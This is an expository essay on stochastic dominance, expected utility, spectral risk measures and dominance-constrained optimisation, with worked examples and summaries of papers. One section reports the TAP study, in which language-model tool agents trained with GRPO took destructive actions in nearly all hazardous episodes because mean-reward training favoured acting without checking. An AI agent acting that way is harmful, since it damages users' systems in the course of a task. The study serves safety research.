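Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replace the single utility function with a set U of utility functions. Lottery X ranks at least as high as lottery Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U. If one function in U gives X the higher expected utility and another gives Y the higher, the pair is unranked. They proved that such a set exists for every reflexive and transitive order on lotteries that satisfies independence and continuity, provided the set of prizes is compact (for example, a closed, bounded range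 of payments). Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, preserves their ranking. Continuity means that a ranking that holds for every pair in a convergent sequence also holds in the limit.

First- and second-order dominance have this form by definition, where U is the set of non-decreasing functions for first-order dominance and the set of non-decreasing concave functions for second-order dominance. The theorem shows that they are typical of incomplete preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought this less satisfactory and didn't pursue it.

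The set U can be much smaller than the definition suggests. According to a 2002 draft of the paper, circulated under the pseudonym Manolo, two sets represent the same order exactly when they generate the same functions through non-negative combinations, limits and added constants. For second-order dominance, the functions −max(η − x, 0) are enough. Their expected values are −F2(η), so the curve F2, with one value per threshold η, represents the order exactly. Turning the curve into a single objective requires someone to decide how much loss at one threshold a gain at another is worth.

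The Manolo draft builds an Aumann utility by adding up utilities from the set with positive weights. For payments between 0 and 10, weighting every threshold in that range equally gives u(x) = −(10 − x)²/20, so S scores −1.8 and R scores −2.5. But if we move more than 7/17 of the total weight (about 41%) to the threshold at 10 and leave the rest spread evenly, R scores higher than S. Both weightings respect second-order dominance, but they give opposite rankings of S and R, the one pair that the order leaves unranked.

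Training on one member of the set carries a different risk. Evren notes that a member may give equal values to two lotteries even though one strictly dominates the other. For example, S and M both have an expected shortfall of zero at the threshold η = 2. A procedure that used only this threshold could therefore choose S, although M pays 5 for sure and S pays 4.

### The verdict alone has no slope

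The most literal way to train with dominance would be to score a model 1 if it dominates some rival and 0 otherwise. For example, the model could be a sure payment c, with c as its parameter and R as the rival. Under second-order dominance, the score is 0 for every c below 5 and 1 from 5 upwards. The gradient is zero at c = 4 and still zero at c = 4.99. At 5 the score jumps and has no derivative. In general, a score that takes only two values is flat everywhere except on the boundary between them.

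The score-function estimator doesn't help here. It can estimate the gradient of an average even when the function being averaged has jumps, but whether one distribution dominates another depends on the whole distribution and isn't the average of any function of a single sampled outcome.

Counting the thresholds at which the model passes would give gradient descent a slope. The sure payment c has an expected shortfall no higher than R's at every threshold up to 2c, so for c up to 5 it passes at a fraction c/5 of the thresholds between 0 and 10. But like any scalar objective, this fraction ranks pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

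### Gradients that conflict

A less wasteful approach keeps the thresholds separate. Each F2(η) is an expectation with its own gradient, and a small step that lowers all of them produces a model that dominates the current one, at least over the thresholds considered. Multi-objective optimisation, which deals with several losses at once, has the same structure. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) defines one set of losses as at least as good as another when none of its losses is larger than the corresponding loss in the other set, and calls two models not comparable when neither set is at least as good as the other. Second-order dominance is the same relation with a continuum of losses, one for each threshold.

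Let g_η be minus the gradient of F2(η) with respect to θ, so that a small step along g_η reduces the shortfall at η. For a finite list of thresholds, a direction d reduces the shortfall at every threshold, to first order, if g_η · d > 0 for every η on the list. Such a d exists exactly when no weighted average of the vectors g_η equals zero, or equivalently, when zero lies outside their convex hull.

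For the proof, first suppose some weighted average of the g_η is zero. Then the same weighted average of the numbers g_η · d is zero for any d, so they cannot all be positive. Now suppose instead that zero is outside the hull, and let m be the point of the hull closest to zero. Because the hull is convex, g_η · m ≥ |m|² > 0 for every η, so m is a common improving direction. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) uses this closest point to choose each step, as does MGDA, an older method that much of the field builds on.

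When the convex hull of the gradients contains zero, the model is "Pareto stationary" and the method stops. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) illustrates this with the losses θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2. At θ = ½ their gradients are ½ and −½, which average to zero, although neither loss is at its minimum.

The model at which descent stops may still be dominated. Hu and colleagues recall that every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but that the converse needs extra conditions such as strictly convex losses. Without them, a dominating model may exist some distance away, where a test based only on local slopes cannot detect it.

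### One family in full

Normal distributions with mean and standard deviation both equal to θ, where θ ranges from 1 to 2, show the difficulty without complications from sampling. In any pair, the distribution with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation, so neither dominates the other at second order, and therefore neither does at first order. This leaves every θ in the range non-dominated.

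The expected shortfalls show the conflict:

| Threshold η | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 0.881 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 2.008 | 1.625 | 1.396 |

Raising θ increases the shortfall below 0 but reduces the shortfall below 3. The shortfall below η = 1 is lowest at an intermediate value of θ, about 1.43.

With z = η/θ − 1, and with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function, the slope is

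∂F2(η)/∂θ = φ(z) − Φ(z).

The slope is positive for thresholds η below about 0.70θ and negative above. At θ = 1.5, it is 0.083 at η = 0 and −0.599 at η = 3. Slopes of both signs occur at every θ, so zero is inside their convex hull. A method that moves only when all thresholds improve would therefore stay where it started.

This is partly due to the choice of family. If the mean μ and the standard deviation σ were separate parameters, the slopes of F2(η) would be −Φ(z) with respect to μ and φ(z) with respect to σ, where z = (η − μ)/σ. Raising μ while lowering σ would then lower F2 at every threshold. If σ were instead fixed at 1, a higher μ would always dominate a lower one, so dominance would rank the whole family. Because a single θ controls both μ and σ here, changing it can only trade risk against return.

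A utility function settles it at once. A risk-neutral person values X_θ at its mean, θ, so the gradient is 1 everywhere and ascent ends at θ = 2. For the exponential utility u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a > 0 measures aversion to risk, the expected utility is −exp(−aθ + a²θ²/2). The certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment with the same expected utility, is therefore

θ − aθ²/2.

For a person with exponential utility, the certainty equivalent has slope 1 − aθ, so the best choice is θ = 1/a whenever that lies between 1 and 2. With a = 2/3, the best choice is θ = 1.5, which is worth a sure 0.75, while θ = 1 and θ = 2 are each worth about 0.67. At θ = 1.8 the slope is −0.2 for this person but 1 for a risk-neutral one, so training on the same data would lower θ for the first and raise it for the second.

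A higher order of dominance doesn't help, for the same reason as with S and R. For any two members θ₁ < θ₂, a risk-neutral person prefers θ₂, but anyone with exponential utility and a > 2/(θ₁ + θ₂) prefers θ₁.

### The largest gap has a kink, and samples overstate it

The dominance gap between a candidate X and a rival Y is the largest value of F2_X(η) − F2_Y(η) over a range of thresholds. A negative gap means the candidate is better throughout the range. The gap also measures by how much a candidate fails, which the yes-or-no verdict does not. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the gap for policies with several kinds of reward, with the current policy as the rival.

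The range of thresholds η has to be limited. Far enough to the left, both F2 curves are zero or nearly zero, so a maximum over all thresholds could never be negative. Cen and colleagues restrict η to an interval [a, b] for this reason and to make the calculation manageable.

A maximum of smooth functions need not be smooth, because the threshold that attains it can change abruptly as θ moves. Where several thresholds tie, the gap has a range of slopes (subgradients) instead of a single gradient. This range is the convex hull of the gradients at the tied thresholds, by Danskin's theorem, which *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) restates for a different problem.

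In the normal family, suppose the rival is X_1.5 and η runs from 0 to 3. At θ = 1.5 the candidate and the rival are identical, so the gap is zero at every threshold. The subgradients run from −0.599 to 0.083, the same hull that indicates conflict. Raising θ to 1.6 increases the gap to 0.008, because of the threshold at 0, and lowering it to 1.4 increases the gap to 0.063, because of the threshold at 3. The gap is therefore lowest at θ = 1.5, where it has a sharp corner. The same would happen with any other interior member as the rival, so minimising the gap against the current model makes no progress in this family.

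Kinks alone are manageable with subgradient methods. Cen and colleagues also suggest adding an entropy term that spreads the weight over several thresholds instead of placing it all on the worst. This makes the maximising weights unique and the gap differentiable.

At each threshold, the average shortfall in a sample is an unbiased estimate of F2. But the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to occur at a threshold where the noise is large and positive, so on average it is at least as high as the true maximum.

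Suppose, for example, that candidate and rival both have R's distribution and that η runs from 0 to 10, so the true gap is 0. With one draw from each, the estimated gap is 10 if the candidate draws 0 and the rival draws 10, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2.5. With N draws from each, the average is about 2.8/√N, or 0.28 for a hundred draws and 0.028 for ten thousand. A candidate that is slightly better than its rival at every threshold could easily look worse at one of them in a sample.

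Choosing the threshold on one half of the sample and measuring the gap on the other half removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the chosen threshold may not have the largest true gap.

Cen and colleagues prove that, with N draws, the error of the estimated gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The first term of their bound is 16(|a| + |b|)/√N, which for thresholds from 0 to 10 is still 1.6 at ten thousand draws. The bound must hold for every distribution, and in the example with R the actual bias is more than fifty times smaller.

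### First-order dominance and sampled step functions

First-order dominance compares F instead of F2. F(η) is the average of a step function that is 1 if the outcome is at most η and 0 otherwise, so the sample estimate of F(η) is the fraction of outcomes at or below η. A small change in θ moves every outcome slightly, but the fraction stays the same unless an outcome crosses η, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero, whatever the derivative of the true F(η).

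For the normal family at θ = 1.5 and η = 3, the true slope of F(η) is −0.32. The pathwise estimate is zero on practically every draw, and averaging more draws does not correct it. Schulman and colleagues give step functions as an example where the pathwise formula fails.

The score-function estimator is still correct, and in this example its variance is about 0.26 per draw. The alternative is to replace the step with an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 over a width controlled by h. Pathwise derivatives then exist, but they are derivatives of a slightly different function. *Diagonalisation SGD* (2024), which studies programs whose if-statements create the same jumps, explains that a sharper curve is more accurate but makes the gradient estimate noisier. With a logistic curve in the normal example, the variance is about 1 at h = 0.1 and about 11 at h = 0.01. Pathwise estimates usually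 have lower variance than score-function estimates, but here their variance is higher because only the few draws near η contribute, and each of those contributes a lot.

Sometimes only smoothing is possible. A policy that acts at random has known action probabilities, so its score is easy to compute. In ordinary supervised learning, the randomness comes from which example is drawn, and θ doesn't affect that. The error's distribution does depend on θ, but usually nobody can write down its density, so the score can't be computed.

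Second-order dominance is easier to train with, because max(η − x, 0) is continuous in x and has only a corner at η. The pathwise formula therefore works, with slope −1 for outcomes below η and 0 for those above. When the threshold is low, however, few draws contribute to the gradient. At θ = 1.5 and η = −3, only about one draw in 740 falls below the threshold, and the rest contribute zero gradient. Kaya and colleagues also smooth the corner to get more stable gradients.

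Discrete outcomes remain hard to handle even for the second order. He and Wu show that, for common discrete distributions, no pathwise estimator can be exact for every differentiable function. They construct one that is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree, and they bound its bias for other functions that have a bounded higher derivative. The shortfall function is not a polynomial, and it has a corner, so neither the exactness nor the bias bound applies to it.

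### Principle and computation

Cen and colleagues give two reasons why machine learning has made little use of stochastic dominance. It is only a partial order, so it can't serve as a general criterion of optimality, and checking it requires comparing two curves at a continuum of points.

The continuum of inequalities is a computational problem with a simple solution for samples. The difference between two estimated F2 curves consists of straight segments that meet at sampled outcomes, so its largest value over [a, b] must occur at one of those outcomes or at an end of the interval. Sorting the outcomes and running through them once finds it, in time only slightly more than proportional to their number. Sampling bias, kinks and flat step functions are also computational problems. More data, subgradients, smoothing or score functions reduce or remove them, though these remedies require more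 computing or reduce accuracy. The flat verdict is also a computational problem if the rival is specified, because the gap can replace it.

When gradients at different thresholds conflict, a direction that improves every threshold still exists if zero lies outside the gradients' convex hull, and it can be computed. Computation can't resolve the conflict if the available models trade one threshold against another. Even with exact gradients and unlimited samples, every θ from 1 to 2 in the normal family would be non-dominated, and choosing among them would require a preference between risk and return, which second-order dominance omits by design.

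## The case for choosing one utility function or risk measure

Lotteries T (1 or 11 with equal chance) and M (a sure 5) are both non-dominated, but a person offered both can take only one. Dominance does not rank them, so something else must settle the choice, such as a considered attitude to risk, a coin toss or, in training, the parameters from which the search happened to start. The case for a scalar objective is that some such preference will enter anyway, and writing it as a formula lets people read, dispute and change it. Ordinary gradient methods can then train on it.

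A well-chosen formula also keeps every ranking that dominance does provide, so the option with the highest score is never a dominated one.

### Maximisers of expected utility are non-dominated

Suppose u is strictly increasing and X strictly dominates Y in the first order. In the quantile coupling, X is never less than Y, and it is greater with positive probability, because otherwise the two distributions would be the same. So E[u(X)] > E[u(Y)] whenever both expectations are finite. This makes u an Aumann utility for first-order dominance, so any option that maximises expected u is non-dominated.

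For the second order, u must also be strictly concave. If X strictly dominates Y, then Y has the same distribution as X + Z + ε, where Z is never positive and ε has mean zero given X. For each value of X,

E[u(X + Z + ε) | X] ≤ u(X + E[Z | X]) ≤ u(X).

The first inequality holds because u is concave, and the second because u is increasing. If u is strictly concave, the first is an equality only if no randomness remains once X is known. If u is strictly increasing, the second is an equality only if Z is zero. If both were equalities for almost every value of X, then X and Y would have the same distribution, which strict dominance rules out. So again E[u(X)] > E[u(Y)].

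Without strict concavity, ties are possible, as between M and R (0 or 10 with equal chance) under the linear utility u(x) = x.

Training rarely finds an exact maximum. If a model falls short of the best attainable expected utility by some amount, another available model may dominate it, but by no more than that amount of expected utility. (Whether every non-dominated option maximises some utility is a separate question.)

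### Why mean minus variance is unsafe

Many people prefer to score an option by its mean minus a penalty for risk. If the penalty is variance, as in Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, a dominated option can get the highest score.

Let A pay 1 for sure and B pay 1 or 3 with equal chance. B never pays less than A, so it dominates A in the first order. B has mean 2 and variance 1, so mean minus twice the variance is 0 for B and 1 for A. This measure ranks the dominated lottery higher because the possible 3 adds as much to B's variance as the possible 1 does.

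A smaller weight on the variance would rank this pair correctly, but the method would still fail on other pairs. If B paid 1 or 1 + d, its mean would exceed A's by d/2 and its variance would be d²/4. For any positive weight λ, B would score below A whenever d is more than 2/λ.

If returns are normally distributed, mean minus a/2 times the variance is exactly the certainty equivalent of the exponential utility −e^(−ax). This utility is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so maximising its expected value cannot select a portfolio that another available portfolio dominates in the second order. Real returns need not be normal, however, and Roman, Darby-Dowman and Mitra warn in *Portfolio Optimisation Models and Properties of Return Distributions* that mean–risk models may select dominated portfolios.

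### Penalising only shortfalls below the mean

The absolute semideviation of X is E[max(μ − X, 0)], the average shortfall below X's mean μ. It equals F2(μ). For B it is ½, so mean minus absolute semideviation is 1.5 for B and 1 for A, which correctly ranks B above A.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that this is no accident. Write δ_k(X) for the k-th root of E[max(μ − X, 0)^k]. If X dominates Y in order k + 1, then μ_X ≥ μ_Y and

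μ_X − δ_k(X) ≥ μ_Y − δ_k(Y).

The proof for k = 1 takes one line:

F2_X(μ_X) ≤ F2_X(μ_Y) + (μ_X − μ_Y) ≤ F2_Y(μ_Y) + (μ_X − μ_Y).

The first step holds because the slope of F2 is a probability and so never exceeds 1. The second step is the dominance assumption at the threshold μ_Y. Rearranging gives the theorem. With k = 2, the penalty is the standard semideviation, which is consistent with first-, second- and third-order dominance.

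Any weight between 0 and 1 on the semideviation also works, because the resulting score is a weighted average of the mean and the full-weight score. But a weight above 1 can rank a lottery below one it dominates. For example, a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has a mean of 0.1 and an absolute semideviation of 0.09. With weight 1.2 it scores −0.008, which is below the score of a sure 0, even though the lottery dominates a sure 0. For any weight above 1, a small enough chance of winning produces the same error. The mean absolute deviation, which counts distances on both sides of the mean, is always twice the absolute semideviation, so its weight must be at most ½.

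An option can tie for the maximum even though another option dominates it. Suppose one lottery pays 2.5 or 7.5 with equal chance, and another pays 7.5 with probability 1/2 and 0 or 5 with probability 1/4 each. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, but all the spreading happens at or below the mean of 5, and both have an absolute semideviation of 1.25. The theorem therefore guarantees a non-dominated option only when the maximiser is unique. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński suggest further minimising deviation among tied options. Variance can be used for this, because among lotteries with equal means a strict second-order dominator always has the smaller variance.

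### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles, with the heaviest weights on the worst outcomes:

SRM(X) = ∫ φ(p) Q_X(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

*Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) works with the negative of this quantity and requires the weights φ to be non-negative, to integrate to 1 and never to increase with p. Equal weights give the mean. Weights of 1/α up to level α and zero beyond it give the conditional value at risk, CVaR_α.

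Non-negative weights are enough to respect first-order dominance, since the dominating lottery has the higher quantile at every p. The second order also needs the weights not to increase. If we put all the weight on the top half of outcomes, R scores 10 and M scores 5, although M dominates R. To see why non-increasing weights avoid this, let D(p) be the integral of Q_X − Q_Y from 0 to p, and integrate by parts for a smooth φ:

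SRM(X) − SRM(Y) = φ(1) D(1) + ∫ (−φ′(p)) D(p) dp.

D(p) is p times the difference in CVaR at level p, so second-order dominance means that D is never negative. Nothing else on the right-hand side is negative either. If φ is strictly decreasing, strict dominance gives a strictly higher score.

CVaR at a single level fails that stricter test in two ways. It ignores outcomes above its level, so CVaR_½ is 1 for both A and B, although B might pay 3. It also weights outcomes below its level equally, which CFA Institute's *Are spectral risk measures respectable enough* (2014) criticises as risk-neutral behaviour within the tail. If B's payment of 1 became 0 or 2 with equal chance, its CVaR_½ would still be 1.

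| Score | A: sure 1 | B: 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus twice the variance | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at level ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Expected √x | 1 | 1.37 |
| Mean minus absolute semideviation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Half the mean plus half of CVaR at level ½ | 1 | 1.5 |

Adding some weight on the mean makes φ positive everywhere, which removes ties between options when one strictly dominates the other to first order. It doesn't separate B from its spread-out version, because they also have the same mean. Strictly decreasing weights separate them. For example, with φ(p) = 2(1 − p), B scores 1.5 and the spread-out version scores 1.375.

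### Training on these measures

The weight a spectral measure gives an outcome depends on the outcome's rank, so the measure is not an expected utility. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) optimises a spectral measure by solving a series of expected-utility problems. The method estimates the distribution of total reward under the current policy and builds a concave function h whose slope at each outcome is the weight φ at that outcome's rank. It then trains the policy to maximise the expected value of h, re-estimates the distribution and repeats. If each problem is solved exactly, the spectral measure never falls between rounds, but the procedure may converge to a policy that is not optimal.

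On a simulated trading task, the average rewards came out as follows:

| Trained to maximise | Mean | Worst half | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

The first three policies each did best on the measure they were trained on. No policy is at least as good as another in every column, so second-order dominance doesn't rank any of the four above another, and the choice of measure determined which policy training produced.

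On a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, training on CVaR at 0.2 gave an average of −13.5 over the worst fifth of landings, while training on the mixture with the mean gave −2.9. Moghimi and Ku blame CVaR's "Blindness to Success", meaning that a policy gets no credit for outcomes above the chosen level, so it may never learn from its good runs. This is a practical argument for putting positive weight on every part of the distribution, but it is tentative because the standard deviations across five training runs were about 15 and 21.

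The measure also has to apply to the total reward. Some methods reapply CVaR at every step, which is simpler but does not in general maximise the CVaR of the total, so the dominance results don't cover them. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compares a step-by-step method with a whole-episode method in trading. The two did about equally well on the worst fifth of outcomes, but the whole-episode method had the higher mean.

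Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, use an exponential utility to train language-model agents that operate software tools. Their test tasks are harmless requests in which a hidden hazard occasionally makes the direct approach destructive. Checking first avoids the damage but costs a little reward every time. The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It aims at the mean reward, and on these tasks acting directly had the higher mean. The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm on their main benchmark:

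| Model | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 |

The TAP agents still completed 94% to 99% of the tasks without a hazard, so they had not stopped acting. Multiplying GRPO's penalties by eight left harm at 94% or more, largely because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which cancels most of the increase.

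TAP also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the case that it maximises one user's utility. The effective risk aversion on the original rewards is 2 divided by that standard deviation, so it changes from task to task and as the policy changes. If a policy picks R with probability q and a sure 1 otherwise, then with very large groups TAP's update raises q when q is above about 0.22 and lowers it when q is below. The policy ends up always choosing R or always choosing the sure 1, depending on its starting q rather than on a fixed utility. Neither outcome is dominated. Dong and colleagues also tried the exponential utility on unscaled rewards, the version to which the theorem applies directly. It led to more harm than TAP on all three models, and on Gemma-3-4B harm rose from 78.9% before training to 99.6%.

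### Who chooses the weights?

The usual objection to choosing one measure is that people pick it and its weights for convenience. Acerbi accepts that financial arguments supply "no natural choice" of φ. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) reports "very little guidance" on the choice. It finds that weights derived from exponential utility behaved sensibly, but those derived from power utility, also a respectable starting point, could behave perversely. Dong and colleagues describe their risk parameter as "the risk aversion of the user rather than a tuning knob", yet they set it to the same value for every model and benchmark and leave fitting it to users for future work.

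The choice of utility function or risk measure can decide whether T or M ranks higher. If we score each by ω times the mean plus (1 − ω) times CVaR_½, T gets 1 + 5ω and M gets 5, so T wins if ω is above 0.8 and M wins if it is below. Dominance gives no reason to prefer ω = 0.7 to ω = 0.9.

Anyone who chooses M over T makes the same judgement about risk, with or without a formula. If a training run stops at the first non-dominated model it reaches, the starting point determines the choice. A scalar objective therefore does not bring in an extra preference, though its weight can still be badly chosen. Fixing a weight before training also differs from choosing between two known options, because the weight settles every trade-off that arises during the search, including ones that nobody considered.

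Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how much the level of CVaR matters by comparing small language models trained at different levels to avoid harmful responses. They used an automated safety score in which higher is better. Over the worst fifth of responses, a model trained at level 0.1 averaged 8.48 and one trained at 0.9 averaged 5.57. Over the worst four fifths, the averages were closer, at 9.14 and 8.74. The model trained at 0.9 may have the higher average once the best responses are included, so these figures do not establish dominance.

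Liu and colleagues then trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input. At four risk levels it had not been trained on, it scored within 0.04 of models trained separately for each level. Someone still has to choose the level, but they can first compare how the model behaves at several settings.

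## The case for requiring dominance over a fixed benchmark

Someone who can't write down a utility function can often point to a distribution of outcomes they would accept, such as the returns of a market index or the results of the policy already in use. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2003), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, built an optimisation problem on this. It maximises an ordinary objective, but only over options that dominate the accepted distribution, called the benchmark:

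maximise f(w) subject to X_w ≽ Y.

The constraint X_w ≽ Y requires the uncertain outcome X_w of decision w to dominate the benchmark Y. If ≽ is second-order dominance, nobody who prefers more to less and does not seek risk would prefer Y to the chosen option. The objective f, often the mean, then determines the choice among the options that meet this constraint. The order only has to compare each option with Y, so those options need not be comparable with each other.

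### A case with three thresholds

Suppose a person can split a stake between S, which pays a sure 4, and T, which pays 1 or 11 with equal probability. With a fraction w in T, they get 4 − 3w or 4 + 7w, and the mean is 4 + 2w, so maximising the mean alone would put everything in T. Suppose the outcome must also dominate, in the second order, a benchmark that pays 1, 4 or 7 with probability ⅓ each.

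To check dominance at every threshold, we only need to compare expected shortfalls at the benchmark's three outcomes, 1, 4 and 7. The benchmark's F2 curve is made of straight pieces that meet at these points. The F2 curve of X_w is convex, so if it is no higher than the benchmark's at both ends of a piece, it is no higher in between. Below 1 the benchmark's curve is zero, and the curve of X_w is also zero there if it is zero at 1. Above 7 the benchmark's curve rises with slope 1, and no F2 curve can rise faster. The argument works for any benchmark with finitely many outcomes, even if X_w has a continuous distribution.

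| Threshold | Benchmark's expected shortfall | Expected shortfall of the split | Condition on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5w | w ≤ ⅔ |
| 7 | 3 | at most 3 | none |

The best split is therefore w = ⅔, which pays 2 or 8⅔ and has a mean of 5⅓.

Tail averages do not allow the same reduction. Checking CVaR only at ⅓ and ⅔, where the benchmark's quantile function jumps, and at 1 is not enough to establish dominance. T passes all three checks: its worst third averages 1, the same as the benchmark's, its worst two thirds average 3.5 against 2.5, and its mean is 6 against 4. But T's worst half averages 1 and the benchmark's averages 2, so T does not dominate. The levels that need checking depend on the candidate, which nobody knows in advance.

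### Convexity

A set of decisions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. When the feasible set is convex and the objective is concave, every local maximum is global, so an algorithm that only moves to better solutions can't get stuck at a poor one.

Second-order constraints give a convex set whenever X_w is concave in w for each random outcome. In that case η − X_w is convex in w, and so are max(η − X_w, 0) and its average, F2(η). Requiring a convex function to stay at or below a constant gives a convex set, and imposing the requirement at many thresholds gives the intersection of such sets, which is also convex. A portfolio's return meets the concavity condition because it is linear in the amounts invested.

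First-order constraints usually fail this test. Suppose the benchmark is R (0 or 10 with equal chance), and there are two bets on the same coin toss. One pays 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and the other pays the reverse. Both have R's distribution, so both dominate R. But half of each pays 5 whatever happens, which is M, and M dominates R only in the second order.

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove in *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering* that this pattern is general. Under fairly weak assumptions, the smallest closed convex set containing every random variable that first-order dominates a benchmark is the set of random variables that second-order dominate it. The tightest convex relaxation of a first-order constraint, in the space of random variables, is therefore the second-order constraint.

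The difference can be large. In the example with the three-outcome benchmark, no split satisfies the first-order constraint. Any split with w above 0 pays less than 4 half the time, compared with a third of the time for the benchmark. The split with w = 0 always pays less than 7, while the benchmark does so only two thirds of the time.

### The multiplier as a utility function

A Lagrange multiplier is a price on breaking a constraint. With a price λ_k ≥ 0 on excess shortfall at each benchmark outcome y_k, the constrained problem becomes a search for a decision w that does well on

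f(w) − Σ λ_k [F2_X(y_k) − F2_Y(y_k)].

Each F2 is an average of max(y_k − x, 0), so if we write u(x) = −Σ λ_k max(y_k − x, 0), this expression equals

f(w) + E[u(X_w)] − E[u(Y)].

The function u is nondecreasing and concave, so the multipliers amount to a risk-averse person's utility function. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved this for second-order constraints in general, with a continuum of thresholds. Their theorem requires a decision that strictly beats the benchmark at every threshold considered, so here too the thresholds must be limited to an interval [a, b]. Linear problems with finitely many outcomes have multipliers even when no such decision exists.

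In the worked case, only the threshold at 4 has a positive multiplier. Increasing w adds 2 to the mean for every 1.5 it adds to the shortfall at 4, so the multiplier is 4/3, and allowing 0.03 more shortfall would raise the mean by 0.04. Subtracting 4/3 times the shortfall from the objective gives the utility x − (4/3) max(4 − x, 0), which has slope 7/3 below 4 and 1 above.

The implied utility depends on what is on offer as well as on the person, so the benchmark does not by itself reveal the person's attitude to risk. If T paid 1 or 13, for example, the same benchmark would give a price of 2. The implied utility also cannot always replace the constraint. With T as it is, every split has an expected utility of 4, and only the constraint selects w = ⅔.

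Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, wrote the second-order constraint in terms of accumulated quantiles instead. The multiplier then becomes a rank-dependent utility, which weights outcomes by their rank, as spectral risk measures do. In the worked case, this utility weights the worst half of outcomes 7/3 times as heavily as the best half.

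### Linear and mixed-integer programs

Suppose the candidate has M possible outcomes x_i with probabilities p_i, and the benchmark has K possible outcomes y_k. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's formulation introduces a variable s_ik for each pair, with s_ik ≥ 0 and s_ik ≥ y_k − x_i. For each k, it requires Σ_i p_i s_ik to be at most the benchmark's average shortfall below y_k. If the x_i are linear in the decision, this is a linear program that standard solvers can solve exactly.

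For first-order dominance, Noyan, Rudolf and Ruszczyński's *Relaxations of linear programming problems with first order stochastic dominance constraints* (2006) uses variables that equal 0 or 1 to show whether outcome i falls below y_k. The total probability of falling below y_k can't exceed the benchmark's. Mixed-integer programs like this are much harder to solve than linear programs of the same size, because the solver may have to search through combinations of zeros and ones.

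Luedtke's *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2008) gives a more compact formulation. It matches each of the candidate's outcomes with a lottery over benchmark outcomes whose mean is no higher, so that the lotteries together reproduce the benchmark. This works because one can reach a dominated lottery by taking away money and adding noise. First-order dominance requires matching each outcome with a single benchmark outcome. Dropping that restriction gives back a second-order program, consistent with the convexification theorem. The number of constraints grows in proportion to M + K, but there are still MK matching variables. With 512 outcomes on each side that is 262,144 variables, and with 10,000 it is 100 million.

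### light-SD

Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, avoided the quadratic growth with a gradient method called light-SD. For second-order dominance it works as follows:

1. Start from a random decision w.
2. Draw N outcomes of X_w and N outcomes of the benchmark.
3. Among the sampled values, find the thresholds at which the candidate's average shortfall exceeds the benchmark's.
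4. Let u(x) be minus the average of max(η − x, 0) over those thresholds.
5. Move w a small step up the gradient of f(w) plus the sample average of u(X_w), and go back to step 2.

The utility function in step 4 serves as the multiplier, and the method rebuilds it from each new batch of data. For first-order dominance, u consists of step functions, which Dai and colleagues smooth to give them usable slopes. Each iteration of light-SD takes memory proportional to N and time that grows slightly faster than N. An interior-point solver for the linear program takes memory proportional to N² and time proportional to N³ per iteration.

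A true multiplier can be as large as necessary, but light-SD spreads a fixed total weight over the thresholds. Dai and colleagues set this total weight to 1 for simplicity and note that users can tune it. In the worked case, 1 is too small if the penalty is the total weight times the largest excess shortfall, as in their theoretical version. Past w = ⅔, each unit of w adds 2 to the mean and 1.5 times the total weight to the penalty. With a total weight of 1, the optimum therefore puts everything in T, which violates the constraint. Any total weight above 4/3 gives w = ⅔.

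The convergence theorem covers second-order constraints with f and X_w concave in the decision. After T steps, the error is of order 1/√T, plus a sampling error of order 1/√N. This error is measured against the best value of the penalised objective, so the penalty weight must still be large enough.

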